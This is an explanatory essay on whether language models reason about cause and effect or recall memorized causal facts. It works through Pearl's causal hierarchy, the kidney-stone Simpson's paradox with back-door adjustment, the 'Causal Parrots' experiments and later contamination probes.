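# Causal reasoning versus recall of memorized causal facts in language models

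## Causal questions, recall and Simpson's paradox

Large language models learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Every day, people ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, causal questions like whether a drug works, why sales fell, or what a new tax would do. The answers are often correct. Researchers disagree about how the models arrive at them, because a model could produce a correct answer either by reasoning about cause and effect or by recalling a causal fact memorized from its training text.

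When a user asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, a language model can answer yes without any data or argument, because the claim appears on thousands of pages in its training text. Now suppose the user pastes in a table of recoveries among patients who took one of two unnamed drugs, explains how the doctors decided who got which, and asks which drug cures more people. No web page contains that answer, so the model has to work it out from the table and the explanation, or guess. Some questions allow both recall and reasoning. If a user supplied survey data on smokers along with the question about lung cancer, the model's "yes" would read the same whether or not it had used the data.

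*Recall* is answering from a causal fact, verdict or worked example memorized from training text. *Causal inference* is deriving a causal answer from the data and assumptions given in the question. *Contamination*, the presence of a test question, its data or its answer in a model's training text, makes the two hard to tell apart in a test. Using questions written after the model's *training cut-off*, the date after which no text entered its training data, offers some protection because the model cannot have been trained on them. This does not help if the question is an old one in new wording.

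Recall is a legitimate source of causal knowledge, and most of what a doctor knows about smoking is recall too. But when recall fails, the wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one. If the case is new, such as a hospital's own figures for a drug that came out last month, the model has no stored answer and may give the answer to a similar-looking case. If the case is familiar but the user has described different circumstances, the stored fact may not apply. With *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer, it is still unclear whether an answer is recalled, because a model can also memorize the working in a textbook solution.

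### Three levels of causal question

Causal questions vary in difficulty, and the standard way of sorting them comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) distinguishes three levels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates them with a headache. Observation questions are about association, such as how often a person takes an aspirin when she has a headache. Intervention questions are about the result of an action, such as whether her headache will go away if she takes an aspirin now. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if she took nothing and the headache stayed, would it have gone away if she had taken the aspirin?

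The first level concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happens to have the value x. The second concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x from outside, which is called an *intervention* and is marked by the *do*. Pearl illustrates the difference with a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales figures may include months when the price was high, but the price was high then for some reason, and customers may respond differently to a sudden doubling.

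According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Passive observation, however extensive, cannot answer a question about an intervention without added causal assumptions. Counterfactual questions cannot be answered by experiment alone, because nobody can treat a patient and then go back and leave the same patient untreated. Before today's chatbots existed, Pearl concluded that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes. The restriction to new interventions matters for language models because their training text is full of experimental results and causal statements. Some researchers therefore hold that the models only recite conclusions other people have already drawn.

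What would it take to answer at all three levels without reciting? Pearl's answer is a *structural causal model* (SCM), a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes and from chance. Peters and Pfister (2017), in *Compute Interventions*, a teaching notebook, use one with nine variables. Only six of them matter for the effect of X on Y:

```
A := 0.8·N_A
C := N_C
K := A + 0.1·N_K
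X := C − 2A + 0.2·N_X
D := −2X + 0.5·N_D
Y := 2K − D + 0.2·N_Y
```

Each N is a separate random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and not the reverse. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. A points to X and also leads to Y through K, so A is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. D lies on the path from X to Y, so it is a *mediator*, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome.

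The equations give a different answer at each level. An intervention that sets X to 3 replaces the equation for X with X := 3. D then averages −6, K still averages 0, and Y averages 6. Among cases where X is only observed to be 3, Y averages about 3.9, because high values of X tend to occur where A is low, and a low A lowers K and Y. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as one with X = 1 and Y = 5. If X had been 3 in that case, with every random draw the same, D would have been 4 lower and Y would have been 9.

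The example also shows why confounders and mediators need opposite treatment. Among cases with the same value of A, Y rises by 2 for each unit of X, which is the true effect. If D is also held fixed, the effect disappears, because X affects Y only through D.

### The kidney-stone table

Real tables of data rarely come with the equations that generated them. The best-known example of what can go wrong without those equations comes from a British comparison of ways to remove kidney stones. Treatment A is open surgery. Treatment B is percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation that removes the stone through a small cut. The figures below, from the Edinburgh lecture slides *Actions and their Effects* (Gutmann, 2025), show successes out of patients treated.

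| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

A did better on small stones, A did better on large stones, and B did better overall. This is *Simpson's paradox*: a comparison that points one way in the whole population and the other way in every subgroup. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) also counts cases where the overall difference disappears without reversing, as it did in the 1951 example of Edward Simpson, the statistician whose name the paradox bears.)

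The totals come from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which reports 273 successes in 350 open operations and 289 in 350 keyhole operations. An operation counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. The abstract does not break these totals down by stone size; the counts in the size columns are the ones reprinted in course notes. The usual table also leaves out the most successful treatment, shock waves that break up the stone from outside the body. They succeeded in 301 of 328 patients (92%), and Charig and colleagues recommended them as the cheapest and quickest option. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) later used the surgical data to teach statistics. This is now a *famous table*, meaning a Simpson's-paradox table printed in many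 textbooks and web pages. The Berkeley admissions figures are another, and their fame makes both doubtful as tests of a language model. A *novel table* is one made for a test, with numbers and a story that are not in the training text.

The reversal occurs because an overall success rate is an average of the subgroup rates, weighted by the share of patients in each subgroup, and those shares differed between the treatments. Large stones, which are harder to treat, made up 75% of A's cases but only 23% of B's. A's overall rate is therefore 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%, while B's is 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%. Bottou (2018) explains in *Confounding* that the shares differed because doctors tried to spare patients open surgery and its complications unless the stones were very large.

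The reversal required two conditions. Stone size had to be associated with both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If both treatments had been used on the same mix of stones, the totals could not have reversed. B's success rate on small stones (87%) also had to exceed A's on large ones (73%). If A's lower rate had been above B's higher rate, no mix of patients could have put B ahead. These conditions do not guarantee a reversal, because the two mixes of patients must also differ by enough and in the right direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal.

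Which operation should a patient have if nobody has yet measured the stone? The question is about an intervention, so the relevant quantity is the success rate if surgeons gave everyone A, against the rate if they gave everyone B. Stone size influenced both the choice of operation and its result, and it is therefore a confounder. *Back-door adjustment* deals with it by averaging the results within each level of the confounder, weighted by how common the level is in the whole population:

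P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size), summed over the sizes.

The back-door adjustment formula is named after back-door paths in the causal graph, which run between cause and outcome and start with an arrow pointing into the cause. Here the path is treatment ← size → success. The formula is valid when the adjustment variables block every back-door path and none of them is an effect of the treatment.

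Among the 700 patients, 87 + 270 = 357 had small stones and 263 + 80 = 343 had large ones. The weights are therefore 357/700 = 0.51 and 343/700 = 0.49, the same for both operations:

A: (81/87) × 0.51 + (192/263) × 0.49 = 83.3%

B: (234/270) × 0.51 + (55/80) × 0.49 = 77.9%

At the adjusted rates, treatment would succeed in about 583 of the 700 patients if all had A and about 545 if all had B. B leads by 4.6 percentage points in the raw totals, but A leads by 5.4 after adjustment.

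The result depends on whether the graph is correct. Peters and Pfister rightly introduce theirs with the words "let us assume". Bottou points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its success, and that nobody can tell from these figures whether accounting for it would reverse the conclusion again.

Even given the causal graph, the table can't answer the counterfactual question of whether A would have cured a patient with a large stone whom B failed to cure. For large stones, A succeeds in 73.0% of cases and B in 68.8%. If A cures everyone B cures and a few more, it would have cured only about 14% of the patients for whom B failed. If the two operations fail on entirely different people, A would have cured all of them. The table is consistent with both possibilities and everything in between. Choosing among them requires the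 equations for individual patients, as in the SCM above.

### Totals or subgroups

The same eight kidney stone counts are enough to show that subgroups are not always right and totals are not always misleading, though the example may suggest otherwise.

The same numbers could come from a different study, in which A and B are drugs and a coin toss decided which of 700 patients got which. The columns for small and large stones now represent normal and high blood pressure one month after treatment began. B brought 270 of its 350 patients to normal blood pressure, while A did so for only 87 of its 350. Patients with normal blood pressure recovered more often on either drug. Blood pressure is now a mediator, and B helps patients largely by lowering it. Because of the coin toss, nothing influenced both the choice of drug and the recovery, so the total recovery rates of 83% for B and 78% for A already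 give the effect of each drug, and B is the better drug. Someone who still used the back-door formula to adjust for blood pressure would get 83.3% for A and 77.9% for B, as before, and would recommend the worse drug.

*Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) draws the same contrast, using the subgroup figures when stone size is a confounder and the totals when blood pressure is a mediator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, statistics alone cannot distinguish the two structures, because any data that one generates could also have come from the other. Neither more patients nor a better statistical test would help. In *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, Arah (2008) therefore treats the choice between the combined table and the sub-tables as a causal decision about which variables to adjust for. That decision requires knowing how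 the data arose, for instance that a stone has its size before the surgeon picks an operation, while next month's blood pressure comes after the drug.

Definitions of confounding that leave out causation can include variables that should not be adjusted for. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Charig, 1995), a letter replying to Julious and Mullee, quotes their description of confounding as arising when exposure and outcome are both "strongly associated with a third variable". Stone size meets that description, but so does blood pressure in the invented drug trial, where adjusting for it would be a mistake.

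A theorem of Pearl's explains why the reversal feels impossible to most people. If an action raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup, it must also raise it in the whole population, provided the action does not change who belongs to which subgroup. In the kidney case, an operation does not change how large the stone was beforehand, so A is better overall and the raw totals are misleading. A drug that lowers blood pressure does move patients between blood pressure subgroups, so the condition fails and the subgroup comparison is no longer a reliable guide to the drug's overall effect. On Pearl's account, people who find the paradox baffling have read "patients who had B recovered more often" as "giving B makes patients recover more often".

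Some third variables are harder to handle because the cause affects the outcome through several routes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills promote thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition, through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If nothing else influences both pill-taking and thrombosis, one can find the pill's net effect by comparing overall thrombosis rates with and without the pill, and should not adjust for pregnancy. Isolating the effect of the blood chemical does require taking pregnancy into account. Both effects are sensible to ask about, so a question to a language model has to specify which one.

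Splitting data into finer subgroups does not guarantee the right conclusion either, even when every variable comes before the treatment. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that for any number of additional factors there is a set of probabilities in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor is added. Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2015), in *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*, give an example with an invented trial of 800 patients, with 200 men and 200 women on the drug and the same numbers on the placebo. Recovery rates are higher on the drug among both men (72% against 58%) and women (54% against 46%). When the data are also split by age, recovery rates are ten points lower on the drug in all four groups. The drug looked better before the age split because 320 of the 400 patients who took it were young,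 compared with 80 of the 400 on the placebo, and young patients tend to recover anyway. Fenton and colleagues present this as a warning about randomised trials, but it is less convincing there because random assignment would almost never produce such an imbalance. The warning does apply to records of ordinary medical practice, such as the kidney-stone data.

*Renaming*, which replaces meaningful variable names with placeholders or invented words while the problem stays the same, should leave a correct answer unchanged. Replacing stone size with later blood pressure changes the causal structure, and therefore the correct answer, even though the numbers stay the same, so it does not count as renaming. The kidney-stone counts already circulate under other labels. The University of Lübeck's *Intervention*, another set of lecture slides, presents them as men and women who did or did not take a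 drug. Sex is a confounder there, as stone size was, so the conclusion is the same. The adjusted rates are given as 83.2% and 78.2% because the subgroup rates were rounded before averaging. Dai and Wang keep the original medical story but use the label A₁ for the keyhole operation, which most versions call B. A model that had stored "the first treatment is better" would pick the wrong operation from their table, and its answer would look no different from a correct one.

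## The causal parrots argument

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without understanding what they mean. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) applies this criticism to causal questions, arguing that a model that answers one correctly is reciting a causal fact from its training text. The paper grew partly out of a remark by Pearl, who had dismissed large models on social media as "castles in the air" without foundations.

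The argument starts from an apparent contradiction. Language models often answer questions about interventions correctly, even though they learn from passively recorded text, which should not be enough to answer such questions.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The *causal hierarchy theorem* formalizes Pearl's claim that a causal question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that for almost every SCM, the facts at a lower level don't determine all the facts at the next. An SCM drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between observation and intervention, because for every SCM there is another that produces the same observational data but implies a different result for some intervention.

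One of their examples concerns a treatment and recovery from an illness. In the records, half the patients got the treatment, half recovered, and the two were unrelated, so that a quarter of the patients fall into each of the four combinations. Perhaps one coin toss decided who got the treatment and a second decided who recovered, in which case the treatment does nothing. But the same records could also come from a population with four equally common kinds of patient:

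| Share of patients | What the records show | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | treated, not recovered | no recovery | no recovery |
| 1/4 | untreated, not recovered | recovery | no recovery |
| 1/4 | untreated, recovered | recovery | recovery |
| 1/4 | treated, recovered | recovery | recovery |

In this second population, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters. The only patients who would benefit went untreated, so the benefit never appears in the records.

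The theorem applies when the data are the only information available. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a note that it is not a general impossibility result, since much of their field works out which assumptions make causal conclusions possible. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), researchers usually assume that only some SCMs are candidates, and they sometimes justify this with background or expert knowledge. The kidney-stone calculation, for instance, relied on knowing how surgeons chose the operation.

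### Causal facts in text

Zečević and colleagues see a loophole in the theorem, because the missing assumptions may be written down in the data. In their example, a researcher could record altitude and temperature in many towns and feed the numbers to a *causal discovery* algorithm, a program that infers from data which variables cause which. The researcher could also read on Wikipedia that temperature falls with altitude. A language model learns the fact the second way, from text. The Pile, a text collection that Meta used to train its OPT model, contained more than 6 GiB of Wikipedia text.

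The article is observational data for the model, which passively receives sentences that other people wrote. But the sentences report what happens when something is changed. Texts also contain false causal claims, which Zečević and colleagues suggest is why models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

Pearl also came to accept the loophole. In Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview for the American Statistical Association's magazine, he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof. He had not considered that the training text might contain causal information, which a program could cite without having seen the underlying data.

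To state the idea formally, Zečević and colleagues introduce the *meta SCM*. One SCM is "meta" with respect to another if its observational data can answer interventional questions about the other. Their example builds on a 2012 article by Franz Messerli, who found that countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more Nobel laureates per person (a correlation of 0.791). Two different SCMs fit these data reasonably well:

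```
Chocolate causes prizes:   X := E₁         Y := 2X + E₂
Wealth causes both:        X := E₃ + E₁    Y := 2E₃ + E₂
```

X is chocolate consumption, Y is the number of Nobel laureates, E₃ is national wealth, and E₁ and E₂ are other influences. Hardly anyone believes that eating more chocolate causes a country to have more laureates.

A simplified version of the second shows how a meta SCM works. Wealth, E₁ and E₂ are fair coin tosses. A country eats a lot of chocolate if wealth and E₁ both come up heads, and has many laureates if wealth and E₂ both come up heads. A quarter of all countries have many laureates. Among the heavy chocolate eaters, the share is one half, because all of them are wealthy. If someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the share of all countries with many laureates would stay at a quarter.

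The meta SCM in this example has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the first SCM, which has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, so forcing up chocolate consumption would have no effect on laureates, and the answer is one quarter. An encyclopedia entry on the subject would serve the same purpose as W.

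The example supports the parrot thesis less than it first appears to. W contains a graph but no probabilities, so the figure of one quarter has to come from ordinary data about countries. Getting from "no arrow" to "no change" also requires causal inference. A system that worked through this example would recall an assumption and derive the answer from it, rather than just repeat an answer it had read.

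### The conjecture

Zečević and colleagues call their central claim the "correlation of causal facts". The sentence "altitude causes temperature" and the question "Does altitude cause temperature?" tend to go together in text. Neither sentence causes the other, since rewording one would leave the other as it was. They go together because the same physical reality lies behind both. A model trained on enough text learns that the question goes with the statement, and it can answer correctly by exploiting that correlation. The conjecture in symbols is:

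f(Q) = A ⟺ f(Q) minimizes training error

Here Q stands for interventional questions about some ordinary SCM, A for the answers contained in the observational data of a meta SCM, and f for the language model. In words, Zečević and colleagues say that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the fact appeared in its training data and was the best response to that question by the standard used in training. They expect the same of a *fine-tuned* model, one trained further on a narrower set of examples, except that the facts may come from those examples.

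The formula is weaker than the wording, which requires that the particular fact appeared in training. Under the formula, a model could reduce its training error either by storing thousands of causal facts one by one or by learning a rule that generates many of them. The questions that could distinguish recall from inference are those with no counterpart in the training text, but it is also unclear how the formula applies to them, because they have no training error to minimize.

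Zečević and colleagues write that proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta SCM that generated the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the best answers in terms of training error, and showing that models do give them as answers. They call the first two requirements "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult" to check, and their experiments address only the third.

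Meeting the third requirement would be little evidence for the conjecture, because a model could also reach the same answer by reasoning. Wrong answers are also compatible with the conjecture, since the model may never have read the fact or may not have retained it. Testing the conjecture therefore requires questions whose answers cannot have been in the training text.

### Chains, invented words and physics

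Zečević and colleagues first tested three models that are now very old: OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), Luminous (2022) from the German company Aleph Alpha, and a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT (2022). They later added GPT-4 (2023). None of the four is a reasoning model. The table gives the share of correct answers. "With examples" means the prompt began with worked solutions to questions of the same type, and the figure is the model's highest score across the numbers of examples tried.

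| Test | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chains, 20 questions | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Causal chains, with examples | 100% | 75% | 80% | – |
| Chains in ordinary or invented words, 15 questions | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |
| The same, with examples | 73% | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| Intuitive physics, 36 questions | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |

A causal-chain question has the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" The chains had 2 to 10 variables. Some questions covered only part of a chain, and others used shuffled statements or random letters. GPT-3 answered correctly on shorter chains but began to fail at six variables, whereas Luminous began to succeed only at six. When told that A causes B and then immediately asked whether A causes B, GPT-3 replied that it did not have enough information.

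A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 75% on this test, more than any of the three older models scored without examples. With one example, Luminous scored exactly 75%. With five or more, Luminous and OPT dropped to between 6 and 8 right answers out of 20, close to the 5 that always answering "no" would get. Zečević and colleagues rightly do not count these gains as better understanding.

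GPT-3's 100% is harder to dismiss, because a model that always gave the same answer could not have scored it. Zečević and colleagues object that the examples supply the train of thought, which the model may simply imitate. But the examples used different letters from the test questions, and no training text could have told GPT-3 how the letters were connected in a particular question, so it had to use the statements in the prompt. This is inference, but it has little to do with causation in particular, since the answers would be the same if "causes" were replaced with "is taller than".

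The second test replaced the letters with words. One set used the chain from rising temperatures to melting poles to rising sea levels, with "people walking faster" replacing one of the links. Another used the made-up words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and a third mixed both. The older models did about as badly as they had with letters. GPT-4, without examples, answered all six questions about invented words correctly and made its only two mistakes in sets that included real things. Zečević and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's use of outside information. If GPT-4 had only been reciting facts, one would expect more mistakes on the invented words, but six questions are too few to be strong evidence.

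The physics questions described simple scenes, such as a ball rolling off a table, and the experimenters accepted any plausible answer. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, all three older models (GPT-3, Luminous and OPT) chose the metal. The experimenters then rephrased the question as an unfinished sentence, stating that the metal being heavier is "what most people say, but in reality". GPT-3 completed it correctly with "they weigh the same", while Luminous and OPT switched to saying that the feathers are heavier. The new wording contained no information about weight, so GPT-3 must already have had what it needed to answer correctly, which shows that a single wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact.

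GPT-4's high scores count less against the conjecture if the model trained on the test questions, and Zečević and colleagues warn that it may have. An earlier version of their paper was already online, and OpenAI's terms allowed the company to use the queries they had sent to GPT-3. They give this warning for the letter chains and the physics questions but not for the word chains, and they call it speculation that they cannot prove. Their queries would not have been much help without the correct answers, but contamination remains possible. It would also fit their theory, in which GPT-4 is in effect GPT-3 fine-tuned on the test.

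### Known causal graphs

The remaining experiments required a model only to recall facts. Zečević and colleagues took six data sets with accepted causal graphs, including the kidney-stone study by Charig and colleagues. They asked the models about every pair of variables in both directions, without giving them any measurements. Each question came in five wordings, such as "Are X and Y causally related?" and "Does X influence Y?", which made 10 questions for a graph with two variables and 100 for one with five.

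They compared the resulting graphs with the accepted ones by several measures, including the *structural Hamming distance*, the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. For the kidney-stone graph, which has only three variables, the average distance was 2.2 for GPT-3, 2.8 for GPT-4, 3.4 for Luminous and 4.0 for OPT. GPT-4 did no better overall than GPT-3. Even for altitude and temperature, the standard example of a fact that anyone can look up, GPT-3's averages imply that it found the arrow with only one of the five wordings and reported no link with the other four.

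The scoring made the models look somewhat worse than they were. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models*, that if A causes B and B causes C, then A does cause C, but a direct arrow from A to C is an error. One of the six graphs is a textbook example in which an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, and the alarm prompts two neighbours, John and Mary, to phone. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether an earthquake causes John to call is correct, but it loses points because the graph has no direct arrow from the earthquake to John's call.

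Unlike the older models, GPT-4 responded to many of the questions about the earthquake example that it had no information about John or Mary and could not tell whether they would call. Zečević and colleagues left these answers unscored, because otherwise a model could avoid every hard question this way. The graph had been in print for years, and a model reciting it would have affirmed its causal links.

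The wording of the question also affected how often the models gave a causal direction. On nearly every data set, all the models did so more often when the question asked for a direction, such as "Does X cause Y?", than when it did not, such as "Are X and Y causally related?" Zečević and colleagues concede that this might mean the models had learned the difference between the two kinds of question "on a causal level".

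In their last experiment, they built a program that answered causal questions by looking up stored sentences. They took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and wrote each pair in five wordings, once in the right direction and once reversed. An OpenAI model then turned all 165,670 sentences into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when the sentences have similar meanings. To decide whether X causes Y, the program found the stored sentence with the most similar embedding and checked whether that sentence was in the right direction or reversed.

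The lookup worked where the database held the right fact. ConceptNet contains "smoking causes cancer" word for word, and the program got that arrow right in all five wordings. It also linked driving style to fuel consumption in four of five wordings, mostly by matching the stored sentence "driving causes lack of fuel". In the fifth, the nearest sentence was the reverse, that lack of fuel causes driving, so the program rejected the arrow. On half the data sets, the program became less decisive about direction when asked for one, whereas the language models had become more decisive. Retrieval by similarity is apparently poor at distinguishing cause from effect, and the models were doing something better than that.

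Zečević and colleagues take these results as evidence for their conjecture, because a model could have learned the correct answers from its training text. They add that a definitive answer is impossible, since they could not test the first two requirements and the models failed "way too often". They conclude that the models are at best weak causal parrots. Unreliable recall is a fair description of the graph results for the models of 2020 to 2022. The chain results have less to do with recall, since the premises were in the prompt.

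### What the theorem leaves open

The paper's main conclusion goes beyond its evidence. Zečević and colleagues write that language models "cannot be causal" for three reasons: models train on text, not physical measurements; nobody explicitly builds causal assumptions into them; and the causal hierarchy theorem rules out causal inference from purely observational data.

The theorem does not support a conclusion this broad. It limits what can be identified from data without assumptions, and it applies equally to people, programs and language models. It does not stop any of them from learning a general method and applying it to assumptions that someone else supplies. A program a few lines long can carry out back-door adjustment without ever having performed an experiment if the user enters a table and a causal graph, because the graph contains the information that the table lacks. Textbooks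 explain the same method in words. Whether a language model can learn it from them and apply it to a hospital's table and an account of how the doctors chose treatments is an empirical question.

A model cannot learn a way around the limits on what data can reveal. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, studied a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, that had learned to infer causal direction from data sets with known answers. They found that the limits still applied, although other researchers had hoped that this kind of training would overcome them. A chatbot that recommends a treatment from a table, with no information about how the data arose, is therefore relying on some assumption, however capable it is.

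The first reason, the lack of physical measurements, conflicts with the third. Thermometer readings from many towns are also observational data, so by the theorem they cannot show that altitude causes temperature unless someone adds assumptions. The discovery algorithm that Zečević and colleagues mention for this task assumes, among other things, that effects are linear and that the random variation is not normally distributed. A model trained on measurements would therefore still need assumptions, as a model trained on text does, although text already contains some.

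The second reason is true, in that engineers do not write structural equations into a language model, but this does not settle what the model learns in training.

Pearl's position in the interview lies between the two sides. He gave ChatGPT a puzzle in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both shoot, and the prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people, but after more prompting it answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl gave this answer an "A+", but maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model and would not apply the solution to an inoculation problem with the same structure.

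Neither the firing squad problem nor the inoculation problem provides strong evidence here. The firing squad problem appears in the first chapter of Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, so ChatGPT could have recalled the solution, and Pearl did not describe a trial of the inoculation problem. His prediction is still worth testing, and later researchers have tested versions of it with renaming experiments.

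Some readers thought Pearl had not gone far enough. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on an internet forum, argues that a powerful enough learner should be able to cross "levels of quoting", moving from reading what other people say about causes to using it. A commenter on the post added that ChatGPT learns both knowledge and decision-making by imitation, so it could display causal reasoning without having acted in the world. Both arguments are about what is possible and don't show that any particular model has done it.

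### Knowing and understanding

A philosophical argument underlies the technical one. Zečević and colleagues distinguish knowing a causal fact from understanding it. In their view, people who work out the effect of altitude from measurements understand it in the usual sense of the word, while those who read about it in an article only know it. They compare their argument to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese correctly, without understanding his answers.

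By this standard, most people do not understand most causes. Few have measured how temperature changes up a mountain, and Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that people simply recall that higher places are colder. They also say that the question of knowing and understanding is unresolved for human minds too. Pearl compared ChatGPT to a student whose teachers could not experiment and had themselves learned from teachers who learned from books. He thought one could learn a lot about causes this way, but that people also have an innate causal template, which they update as they learn.

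A model can also legitimately reason from recalled facts. Suppose someone gives a model a table of kidney-stone results without saying how the surgeons chose the operation. If the model recalls that surgeons tended to reserve open surgery for large stones, and therefore treats stone size as a confounder and adjusts the figures, it has done what a good statistician would do. Its recommendation follows from the recalled fact and the table together.

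Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as parroting. If it includes applying a memorized rule to new premises, then a student who memorizes the back-door formula and applies it correctly to an unfamiliar table is also a parrot, and the word is no longer a criticism. If it means repeating a stored answer, the claim is substantial and experiments can test it, because a model that only repeats stored answers should fail on new cases, however well it does on familiar ones. Searle's puzzle about inner understanding would remain under either definition, and Zečević and colleagues accept that output alone could not settle it.

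### Recall as a useful capability

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues took a more favourable view in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They asked models which of two named variables causes the other, using the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of 108 pairs such as altitude and temperature. The models scored highly, and Kıcıman and colleagues treated this as a useful new capability. (They also tested whether the models had memorized the collection.)

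In an episode of Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast with Kıcıman and his co-author Amit Sharma, one of the researchers said ChatGPT had surprised him. He had believed that causality requires data from interventions and had expected ChatGPT to fail. It said that smoking causes lung cancer, which he attributed to how common the claim is. He then asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it correctly said no. The second answer shows that the model was not just matching words that often occur together, but it could still have relied on recall, because texts on the subject nearly always state the relationship in one direction.

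An analyst who wants a first draft of a causal graph has little reason to care whether a language model recalled the arrows or worked them out, provided that someone checks them. Conventional causal discovery algorithms look for statistical patterns in data, and several graphs often fit the same data equally well. A language model can suggest the direction of causation from the variable names alone. According to Wan and colleagues, this could save much of the expert labour now spent on drawing causal graphs, although asking about one pair of variables at a time is a poor way to recover a whole graph.

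Zečević and colleagues replied that the high scores do not show that models can do causal inference, because the models never use the data. They also doubted the benchmark, whose creators do not guarantee that every listed answer is correct. One of its pairs is the week a cow's milk was measured and the milk's protein content, and they argue that a good score on such pairs is meaningless. The point about the data is sound, but the example is weak, because common sense is enough to tell that the protein in milk can't change what week it is.

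The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zečević and colleagues say that their results complement those of Kıcıman and colleagues, and that language models could provide a starting point for causal discovery. They also report that Kıcıman and colleagues accepted an earlier version of the parrot hypothesis as a reasonable explanation of the high scores. So both groups accept that recall may explain success on familiar pairs of variables. They disagree about how valuable such recall is, and neither group's results show how a model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

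Willig, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since softened his view. In the slides for *Beyond Causal Parrots* (Willig, 2025), a talk at a winter school in Paris, he asks again whether language models can get past the first level of Pearl's hierarchy without acting in the world during training. He answers that "they can free themselves through deliberate reasoning". He cites work by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a system can learn generalizable causal strategies by watching experts intervene and reading their explanations.

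Willig now draws the dividing line elsewhere. He thinks understanding requires knowing the conditions under which A causes B, not just that it does, and adapting when those conditions change. In one of his examples, a judge notices that fatigue biases her decisions when cases are complex, so she knows when the link between fatigue and bias is active. The kidney-stone case allows a similar test. If the hospital began assigning operations by coin toss, stone size would no longer influence which operation a patient received, and a model that understood this in Willig's sense would answer that adjusting for stone size was no longer necessary.

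## Tests of whether a model has already seen the answer

A correct answer to a causal question is evidence of understanding only if the model had not already read the answer. This is difficult to check because companies seldom publish the text their models trained on. Researchers have looked for prior exposure by asking models to complete published data sets from memory, counting causal statements in the few public training collections, and writing questions from material that appeared after the training cut-off. These methods mostly measure whether a model could have recalled an answer, not whether it did, and two studies have found that models did badly even on material that was probably in their training text.

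### Completion probes

In a *completion probe*, a researcher gives a model part of a published data set and asks for the rest. If nobody could work out the missing part, such as the exact figures in the next row of a table, a correct completion means the model memorized it.

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, on which their models had scored so highly. GPT-4 was given part of a data table from the collection and recovered 61% of the rest, according to *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 had therefore been trained on at least some of the collection, so its high score is poor evidence of causal inference. But GPT-4 may not have taken its answers from there, because many other pages mention facts such as that higher places are colder. A model that had never seen the collection might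 have done just as well.

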